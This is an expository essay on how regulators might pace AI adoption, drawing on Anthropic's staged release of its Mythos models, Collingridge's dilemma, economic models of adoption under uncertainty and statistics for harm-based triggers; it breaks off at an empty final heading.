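# Can Regulators Set the Pace of AI Adoption, and by Which Signals?

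## What it means to pace a technology, and who can do it

Pacing a technology means changing how fast people build it, release it or take it up, rather than permitting it or banning it outright. A health ministry that lets ten hospitals use a new scanner this year and a hundred next year is pacing the scanner. Governments have done this with medicines for decades, and with self-driving cars more recently. The best-known calls to pace artificial intelligence (AI) concern how fast companies build new systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed legal speed limits in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A public authority needs different tools to pace how fast everybody else uses what such companies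 build.

### Building, releasing and using

Development means building a system, deployment means making it available for real use, and adoption means people and organisations using it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models show how separate the three can be. They are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and their cybersecurity skills could help attackers as well as defenders.

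Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but did not open them to customers in general until June, when it had stronger safeguards in place. In between, the company gave access to selected users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes the first group, a consortium of technology companies. By early June, Anthropic was expanding access to around 200 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first (9to5Mac, 2026). Although deployment was slow, Anthropic kept developing models and released another, Claude Opus 4.8, during the same months.

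In November the company did the reverse and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Customers noticed nothing, since the delay didn't affect the availability of existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

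Adoption can lag even when the other two continue. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. A bank whose rules forbid suppliers to hold its data that long may have to go without the model, even though Anthropic has finished it and is willing to sell it.

### Markets and public bodies

Under market pacing, prices, profits, liability, insurance, finance and firms' ability to absorb something new set the speed. Customers will use a model only for work that is worth more to them than the price. Mythos 5.2, for example, costs from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, and a faster mode costs twice as much. A company that expects to be liable for the damage its product does has a reason to test for longer. Insurers can refuse cover or charge a premium that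 makes a launch pointless, and investors can withhold funding. Firms also need time to retrain staff and rearrange work, whatever the product costs.

The great convenience of all this is that nobody has to choose a speed. But buyers and sellers mainly weigh the gains and losses that affect them, and they count harm to outsiders only if a court or a law makes them. Competition also discourages delay, because a firm that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

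In administrative pacing, a public body sets the speed. It can require approval before a product is sold, issue staged permits that allow a little use first and more later, or cap the number of units in service. It can also tax use, which is a hybrid of administrative and market pacing because the authority sets the rate and the market determines how much use remains. Finally, it can suspend a product. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. The company later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

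A public body can weigh harms that no buyer or seller feels, but to do so it needs information about what is happening inside firms and legal power over the issue. With AI, it often lacks that power. Marchant points out in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many concerns about AI, including technological unemployment and biased algorithms, lie outside the jurisdiction of every existing agency.

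### Rules that respond to evidence

An authority can set the pace most simply with a fixed timeline, which begins or ends a stage on a date set in advance. It can instead use an adaptive rule, which changes the permitted pace when a stated measurement changes.

Suppose a city lets a company run 100 delivery robots on its pavements. A fixed timeline would allow 500 robots from 1 July, regardless of how the first 100 performed. An adaptive rule needs more parts. The city needs a signal, a measurement it uses to decide whether to go faster or slower, such as injuries to pedestrians per 100,000 deliveries. The deliveries are the exposure, the amount of use by which the city divides a count of harms to get a rate. The rule also needs a trigger, the value at which a stated action follows, say two injuries per 100,000 deliveries over three months. Someone must have the authority to act, here the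 transport office, and an instrument that changes the speed, such as a cut in the fleet to 50. Finally, the rule needs a condition for returning to the earlier speed, perhaps three months below one injury per 100,000 deliveries, because without one a temporary cut can become permanent by neglect.

Such a rule can raise a false alarm or respond late. If two unlucky accidents push the rate over the line although the robots are no more dangerous than before, the city has a false alarm. If a faulty software update makes the robots more dangerous in January and the rate crosses the line only in April, the detection delay is three months. The city can shorten this delay by tracking near-collisions logged by the robots' sensors. These are a leading indicator because they rise before people get hurt, whereas injuries are a lagging indicator because they rise only after the harm has occurred.

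*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) checks eight European Union laws on the digital economy, all adopted between 2022 and 2024, against 14 criteria covering monitoring, triggers, powers of revision and institutional learning. It studies how the laws themselves are updated, which is slower than adjusting a fleet of robots but involves much the same components. Nearly all the laws require reviews, typically every three to five years, but only the Digital Services Act gives regulators anything close to a live feed of data.

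Companies can plan around a fixed date, and no one can dispute it or manipulate the data behind it. Schrepel himself warns that rules officials can alter at will threaten legal certainty. He also wants regulators to be able to both tighten and loosen a framework, since one that can only tighten drifts into over-regulation and one that can only loosen invites capture by industry. But fixed dates do not adjust to events. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, which made the scheme incoherent. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter whose duties begin when a model passes a computing threshold, and Schrepel thinks this repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft.

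Real commitments often mix the two kinds. Anthropic's training delay is set to end in January, but Amodei said he could extend it if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay therefore has an instrument, an authority and a condition for resuming, but the condition is the company's own satisfaction, which no outsider can check against a number. Anthropic's other new practice, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, is a short fixed timeline.

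### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that lets a technology spread too fast exposes people to harms it would have discovered by waiting longer, while one that holds it back too long deprives people of the benefits. Amodei names both errors, and he knows personally how much lost time can matter, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The harm from moving too slowly is usually harder to see than the harm from moving too fast. A patient injured by a new drug can be identified and may sue, but a patient who dies during the approval lag (the delay between a drug being ready, or on sale elsewhere, and its authorisation) is recorded as dying from the disease. Officials know that the injury is more likely to bring them before a parliamentary committee. Similarly, but on a larger scale, where caution about nuclear reactors keeps coal plants running, few people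 will blame that caution for the deaths coal causes. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the eventual toll of the Chernobyl reactor disaster at roughly 4,000 deaths, and deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone.

This asymmetry has limits. According to the same article, an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable buyers, while its harms tend to be diffuse and delayed. Excessive speed is easy to see when it ends in an explosion or a poisoning. But slow, thinly spread damage can be as invisible as the harm from a cure that came late, and some of the harms people fear from AI are of this kind.

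The errors also differ in how far anyone can repair them. Irreversibility is the extent to which use cannot be undone once harm is discovered. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos because customers reach it through the company. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had been public, anyone could have kept a copy, and an order to suspend it would have come too late.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

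Both errors would be easier to avoid if a technology's harms were known early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* why they usually aren't. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Later generations could measure the pollution, but by then too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

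Collingridge's remedy was to give up on prediction and prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. He also advised keeping options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, give the example of building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have known how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy concluded that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and total lock-in, where people can predict some things with some confidence.

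The record since 1980 supports Croy. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before acting, but they did eventually clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this was possible because a new machine may emit pollutants whose chemistry has long been well understood. The article counts such late control as a success only if the environment could withstand the delay.

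Pacing is an attempt to prolong that middle period by keeping use small enough to change and large enough to learn from. Whether it can work depends on how the authority learns about harms. Some harms appear only with wider use (learning by doing), while others appear with time, whatever the scale of use (learning by waiting). Slowing adoption gives the authority time to discover the second kind with little sacrifice, but it delays evidence of the first kind. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

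The "pacing problem" is the tendency of law to fall behind technology, which is different from pacing a technology. The phrase is the subtitle of a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, argues there that law is based on a static view of the world, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air duties to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. His remedies include clauses that make laws expire unless renewed, and management that is adjusted in response to feedback.

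Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes two possible responses, speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology. She calls the first less controversial but thinks lawmakers dismiss the second too readily. To show the speed lawmakers face, she notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

### Medicines, cars and electricity

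Attempts to pace AI are recent, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Drug approval is the obvious place to look, because a public body must approve each new medicine before patients can get it, and has changed the speed of its reviews often enough for researchers to study the results. The main difference is that a drug has a stated purpose that reviewers can judge it against. Schrepel notes that the same AI model may diagnose illness and write stories, so a regulator would first have to know which use it was being asked to approve.

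Authorities have let self-driving cars, which use AI, onto the roads in stages. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and a crash happens at a known place and tends to leave a wreck and a police report. Bad advice that a chatbot gives in private may leave no trace that anyone could count, and it is far from clear what unit of exposure would correspond to a mile.

Like AI, and unlike the other two, electricity is an input to almost everything, and governments have opened electricity markets both by date and by condition. But a grid is a physical network whose risks lie in a limited number of facilities run by technically competent organisations. AI capabilities spread much more easily from one supplier to another. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Constantin reported that by October the company was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting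 software flaws.

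## When economic models say adoption should be slowed

Economists who study innovation usually worry that useful technologies spread too slowly. Since 2023 several have asked when a technology might spread too fast, and they disagree. Given the same odds of harm, everybody adopts at once under one set of assumptions and waits under another. The results depend most on assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful and whether they can stop using it afterwards.

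### Waiting for a disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a formal case for slowing adoption. Their model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster, and nobody knows in advance whether this will happen. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused. The sectors then want to switch back, but each has some chance of being stuck. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it is clear that pupils are learning less.

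Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, as people judge it at a given moment. As long as nothing happens, μ falls according to the equation

μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

where μ′ is the rate of change and λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 0.05 a year, an average wait of 20 years. They start μ at 0.2, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser misuses too. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a disaster start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over t years. After 20 quiet years they are 0.25 × e^(−1) = 0.092, which makes μ about 0.084.

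Now suppose a planner wants the most output net of damage. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should let a sector switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of disaster and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output, O, and suffers damage of dN, which the new technology's output, N, only partly offsets. Dividing by ρ − g, where ρ is the discount rate, converts a yearly sum that grows at rate g into its present value.

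In the worked example, ρ is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year, half of the sectors using the new technology get stuck, and d runs from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. For the safest sector, the second term in the bracket is zero and the right side is 1.25μ times the old output. At the start, the new technology would have to be 25% better than the old one to be worth the risk, but after 20 quiet years it would have to be only 10.5% better. The two technologies begin equal, and if the new one grows at 2.6% a year, it is about 13% better after 20 years, so the safest sector has already switched, in about year 18. Before that, no sector should use the new technology. The shares below follow from the same formula.

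| Quiet years | μ | Sectors using it, growth of 2.6% | Sectors using it, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 0.084 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.053 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.033 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.020 | all | 58% |
| 60 | 0.012 | all | all |

Acemoglu and Lensman put full adoption at about 40 years when the technology grows more slowly and almost 60 when it grows faster, although the table shows that adoption starts slightly earlier in the faster case. Full adoption takes longer because a stuck sector's damage grows along with the technology, and the present value of that damage is calculated by dividing by ρ − gₙ, which shrinks as growth rises. A net loss that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Delay meanwhile sacrifices relatively little, since most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future and a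 later start hardly affects them.

That result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption, as usual. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the growth rate (3.8%) being just below the discount rate (4%), so the direction of the effect is more believable than the extra 20 years.

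Firms in this model have some reason to wait because a disaster would hurt them too, but they count only their own losses. In one illustration, each firm's loss is the square root of society's, so a firm in the most dangerous sector acts as if the damage were 2.2 instead of 5. With the slower growth rate, firms then finish adopting more than ten years too early.

A government could correct this by taxing AI use in each sector at a rate equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. A single tax for all sectors is much easier to run but cannot change the order in which they adopt. Suppose AI-written disinformation would greatly harm democracy while barely harming the social media platform that carries it, whereas a factory would bear most of the damage from its faulty robots. Without a tax, the platform would adopt first. The same tax on both would delay both, but the platform would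 still adopt first, although society would want it to adopt last. A single tax can give the best result only if the sectors rank in the same order by firms' own losses as by society's losses.

For other cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors below some level of danger are free to adopt the technology and the rest may not use it until a set date. They show that when firms ignore part of the damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation, and that combining a sandbox with a tax is better than using either alone.

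In this model, μ falls according to a formula as long as no disaster occurs, so the planner could calculate on the first day when each sector should switch, publish the dates, and change them only if a disaster occurred. The model therefore supports slower adoption but gives hardly any support to adaptive rules, because a fixed timeline with an emergency stop would work just as well.

### Harms that appear only with use

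On the slower-growing path, nobody uses the technology for 18 years, yet people grow steadily more confident that it is safe, because the model assumes they learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave learning from early use to future work.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, considers the opposite case, in which harm shows only through use. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning". His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share x of possible users who adopt. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period is also x, so adoption by 30% of possible users gives a 30% chance of discovery.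 Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. The probability of harm is again μ, and the second period counts for a fraction δ of the first.

This example uses b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when b exceeds μd, so a planner would adopt only if they put the probability μ below 0.25. They would adopt at 0.2 but not at 0.3.

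Suppose first that users can stop whenever they like. Full adoption in the first period yields b − μd on average and reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. In the second period everyone carries on if it is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise everyone stops. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

At μ = 0.2 this is 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92. At μ = 0.3 it is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43, so even the pessimist should adopt fully, accepting an expected loss now in return for knowing what to do later. Partial adoption does worse in both cases. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 0.39. Gans's January 2024 draft mistakenly prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the cut-off to 0.61. At μ = 0.5, which is below that cut-off, full adoption would lose 0.55 on average. The mistake doesn't change his general conclusion, and the abstract of the published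 version, Gans (2025), repeats that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially where adoption is reversible.

If users can't stop, the same experiment is more dangerous, because whoever adopts in the first period is still using the technology in the second even if it proves harmful. When no harm has come to light, the planner extends use to everyone. Adding up the possible outcomes gives

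(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of learning. It is zero when nobody adopts, since nobody learns anything, and zero again when everybody does, since the discovery comes too late to spare anyone. At μ = 0.2 the best share is 0.69, worth 0.43, against 0.38 for full adoption. At μ = 0.3 the best partial share is 0.38, which loses 0.07 on average, so the planner should not adopt at all. (The draft's printed formulas for this case don't follow from its payoff either, and would allow some adoption at 0.3.)

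As μ rises, the best share of users adopting declines slowly to about 41%, then drops abruptly to zero when μ reaches roughly 0.286. A planner who estimates μ at 0.28 should therefore let about 42% of users adopt, but should let none adopt if the estimate is 0.29.

This result is in tension with Gans's own policy advice. In his column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause because he thinks AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse. With the numbers above, however, a small experiment is never optimal in his model. When use is irreversible, the best share is either zero or at least 41%. When use is reversible and μ is 0.3, a trial covering less than 22% of users is a pure loss, because even a clean result would leave the planner too worried to go on. The problem is the model's assumption that a trial in 5% of places has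 only a 5% chance of finding the harm. A closely watched trial might do far better, and the case for small experiments depends on it doing so.

Learning by doing can also make adoption too slow, because the first users of a technology produce information that benefits others. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies irreversible adoption in which people ignore this benefit to others. Taken alone, that tends to cause too little early use, the opposite of the error firms make in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Determining which error is larger in a given market requires empirical evidence beyond either model.

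### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that the planner knows as much as anyone else. The company that sells an AI system normally knows more about it than a regulator does and may have good reason to keep quiet. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, start from that gap in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, the firm and the regulator learn both by doing and by waiting. Some harms may become apparent only through both, like a side effect that is visible only after many people have used something for years. The model also assumes that scaling up the technology is irreversible. The scale can stand for development or deployment, so the results apply to either.

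Amodei has proposed legal speed limits for AI companies. In this model, an adaptive speed limit is specifically a cap on the scale the technology may reach by each date. The firm pays no penalty at or below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The cap depends only on what the regulator has learned so far, and it never falls.

A regulator might cap an AI tutor at 10,000 pupils in its first year, then raise the cap to 100,000 in the second if those pupils' exam results hold up. If they don't, the cap stays at 10,000. The regulator could also freeze growth earlier, say at 6,000 pupils, if bad results arrived during the first year. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that scaling cannot be undone, so the regulator could not return pupils to their old lessons. A rule that allows adoption to be reduced, for example by halving a fleet of delivery robots, is a stronger tool.

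The regulator finds the right cap by imagining that it runs the technology. It works out how far it would take adoption by each date, given what it would know by then and what it might still learn, and sets the cap at that level.

The paper's main theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. A rule's worst case is how badly society would fare under the least favorable combination of private knowledge and preferences that the firm might have. The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then beat a regulator steering the technology directly, so that outcome is the most any rule can guarantee. If the firm does know more, it will either scale up to the cap, as the regulator would have done, or hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm is more eager than society to scale up, because it gains more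 from success or suffers less from failure. So when the firm's information is bad enough to make it hold back, society is, on average, better off for it.

A second theorem deals with whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. Many rules fail this test, and a firm that expects the regulator to give way may stop early or push ahead just to influence the next version of the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is time-consistent and has the best worst case.

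The usual attraction of a fixed timeline over an adaptive rule is that officials can't easily go back on a date set in statute. In this model, officials don't need that constraint, because they would choose the same rule again each year. But the model assumes that the regulator wants exactly what society wants. A real regulator may loosen a cap because an industry has lobbied it or an election is near, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

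The theorems also assume that the regulator has extensive knowledge and power. It must know how good or bad the technology would be at every scale and how its own evidence will arrive, and be unsure only whether the technology is the beneficial or the harmful kind. It must see the actual scale at each date and be able to impose a penalty so heavy that no firm would ever pay it. It also regulates a single firm, whose customers cannot turn to a foreign supplier or a freely copied model. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. They also think that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since the more powerful systems built afterwards had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

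Besides learning, people may be able to use the time to reduce the harm, by passing laws or doing safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe in this way, at a rate that falls as it scales.

### Why a cap instead of a tax

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can get the pace right with taxes because it knows how much damage to expect in each sector. Taxes do much worse when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator whose beliefs stay fixed while a firm learns privately as it develops a technology. If the firm pays a constant tax on each further step, it will stop when its own view of the technology becomes bad enough. In the worst case, every step without bad news leaves the firm just optimistic enough to pay the tax and take the next one, even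 though a regulator with the same information would have stopped long before. Under some preferences, society's losses can be arbitrarily large.

Their remedy is to charge a single entry fee, then no further tax up to a hard quota. Because individual steps aren't taxed, the firm responds fully to bad news and stops early if it gets any. The quota stops a firm that would otherwise continue on weak optimism. If the regulator learns too, the best quota tightens or loosens as the regulator's own beliefs change, regardless of what the firm reports finding.

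In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar conclusion about taxes for a different reason. Developers differ in how risky they think their systems are, and a regulator can't observe those expectations, so a tax set to make firms pay for expected harm fails to produce the best outcome. They instead propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

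These arguments favour administrative pacing over a tax only where firms know a lot that regulators don't. They are weaker for adoption than for development. A hospital or bank deciding whether to use a chatbot may know little more about its dangers than regulators do, and capping thousands of such users is much harder than capping a handful of developers.

### Which assumption reverses the advice

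Suppose we change one assumption in Gans's model, so that a laboratory would detect a harmful technology half the time, whether or not anyone has adopted it. With b, d and δ as before, the best policies are as follows.

| How people learn | Can users stop? | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | Everyone adopts now | Everyone adopts now |
| Through use | No | 69% adopt now | Nobody adopts |
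| In a laboratory | Yes | Everyone adopts now | Wait, then adopt if the laboratory finds nothing |
| In a laboratory | No | Wait, then adopt if the laboratory finds nothing | Wait, then adopt if the laboratory finds nothing |

At μ = 0.3 with reversible use, changing only the source of learning changes the advice from adoption by everyone to adoption by no one. If harm shows only through use, nothing can be learned about it during a pause. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary of Gans's argument published by Economic Policy, states that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". If the harms can be studied in a laboratory, a worried planner has no reason to expose anyone in the meantime.

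Irreversibility matters just as much. When people learn through use, it changes the advice at 0.3 from full adoption to none. It also gives even the optimist at 0.2 a reason to wait for laboratory tests. With these numbers, the optimist should wait only if the tests would catch a harmful technology at least 37% of the time. Better testing before release therefore strengthens the case for delay, because waiting is then more likely to reveal harm.

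The size of the damage, d, can also reverse the advice. If the authority could cut d from 4 to 2, say by preparing help for people who would be hurt, everyone should adopt at μ = 0.3 even when use is irreversible. Gans treats such preparation as a partial substitute for learning, because a planner has less need to discover a harm it can cope with.

Which row applies to AI depends on the harm. A developer can test whether a model helps people break into computer systems before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But it can't test in advance how wages will change when a million firms use the same model, or how pupils' habits will change once all their classmates have an AI tutor. Gans observes that tests detect an AI system's direct effects but miss what happens after people adjust to it. So a single speed for AI adoption would be wrong for at least some of its harms. Delay makes sense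 for harms that tests can find and users can't undo. For harms that appear only in use, delay helps only if it makes use safer or easier to reverse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's two papers help show when a regulator should limit the speed of adoption rather than its scale. In the main version of the 2024 model, people learn only by scaling up, and the best rule caps how far the firm may go, regardless of the date. The 2026 model adds learning by waiting, and the cap then changes over time. If time brought no knowledge and no protection, a regulator would gain nothing by spreading the same growth over more years.

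### Slowing automation to protect workers

Slowing adoption can also make economic sense without any uncertainty about danger, because workers displaced by machines may need years to find comparable work and many can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that firms therefore automate too fast even if efficiency is the only goal, because they ignore that they are cutting workers' incomes just when those workers most need the money. The best tax on automation in their model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall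 gain at 4%, so the estimate is sensitive to how the model is built. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, justify a tax by workers' hardship alone. They arrive at a rate of 7.5–10% on the technologies that replaced routine jobs in the United States, applied from 1985 to 1995 and then phased out. They estimate no gain from slowing technological progress itself, because slower progress makes every use of a technology worse, while a tax holds back only the uses that were barely worthwhile. Their results therefore favour slowing adoption rather than development, at least for workers' sake.

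### What a regulator would have to measure

The models for displaced workers depend on numbers that governments can collect: how far earnings fall in automated jobs, and how quickly people leave those jobs for others. Lehr and Restrepo put the second at 2.7% a year for American workers in routine jobs. A tax tied to these numbers would be a workable adaptive rule, though both are lagging indicators.

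The models of danger depend on the probability that the technology is harmful, which is much harder to measure. Acemoglu and Lensman's 40-year figure assumes a starting probability of 20%. With 2% instead, and everything else the same, their formula reaches full adoption in about 14 years. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentiles for extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100. Counting incidents will not settle a disagreement that wide for some time, and in Gans's irreversible case, a difference of one percentage point in the probability can decide between substantial adoption and none. An authority therefore could not justify publishing an optimal speed based on such an uncertain estimate.

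The rate λ, at which a hidden danger would show itself, is no easier to estimate, because there is no record of a disaster that has never happened. Yet it determines how much a year without disaster should reassure regulators. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growing case, an average wait of 10 years instead of 20 brings full adoption forward to about year 32, while a wait of 40 years delays it to about year 51.

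Irreversibility is easier for a regulator to assess and change. A regulator can find out whether hospitals still have staff who can do a job without the software, how long a bank would take to change supplier, and whether anyone can recall a model after its release. It can also make adoption easier to reverse, for instance by requiring firms to keep a fallback in working order. In Gans's model with μ = 0.3, making use reversible is enough to change the optimal policy from adoption by nobody to adoption by everyone.

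His argument for speed also assumes that wide use reveals harm, which depends on someone monitoring for it. Suppose that, even under full adoption, the authority would detect a harmful technology only with probability m. At μ = 0.3, with reversible use, full adoption is then worth −0.38 + 0.81m, which is positive only if m is above about 0.47. If m is lower, the planner should not adopt at all, because people would bear the damage in the first period and probably still not know about it in the second.

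## How much evidence a trigger needs

A rare harm can go undetected for years even when the authority is looking for it. An adaptive rule can't change faster than its evidence arrives, and simple statistics show how fast that is.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Suppose surgeons have performed a new operation n times and no patient has died. If the true chance of death is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still believable, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that gives a clean record a 5% chance:

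(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above 3%.

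*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need less than seven weeks, but the authority would first have to let 10,000 unproven cars onto the roads.

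A fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate are better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and they call for pilot studies and for regulation designed to change as knowledge grows. But such regulation would be nearly useless if it relied on counting deaths in a small pilot.

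### A trigger on monthly reports

Triggers are easier to set for more common harms. Suppose an authority receives an average of 4 reports a month of injuries involving some AI product, and slows the product's spread whenever it receives 9 or more in a month. If the reports are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k reports in a month follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, where λ is the average. When λ is 4, the chance of 9 or more is 2.1%, so the authority gets a false alarm about once in 47 months. If the injury rate doubles, λ becomes 8 and the chance rises to 41%, so the trigger fires after about 2.5 months on average.

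Moving the trigger changes both figures.

| Reports needed in a month | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if the rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 8 | 20 months | 1.8 months | 3.9 months |
| 9 | 47 months | 2.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 | 10 years | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| 11 | 29 years | 5.4 months | 23 months |

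How high to set a trigger depends on how much harm false alarms and missed problems would do. If a slowdown does little harm and is easy to reverse, an authority can accept a false alarm every year or two. A rule that shuts down an industry needs a higher trigger, but the authority will then probably miss a 50% rise in injuries for a year or more.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the authority knows the normal average. If it has estimated the average from one year's 48 reports, the true figure could easily be 5 a month instead of 4, and false alarms would then come every 15 months. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for disease surveillance. Uncorrected alarm limits based on estimated averages gave false alarms more often than intended in 40–60% of cases. Reports also tend to cluster. If every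 accident produced two reports, the average could still be 4 a month, but the trigger of 9 would give a false alarm every 19 months.

### More use and more reporting

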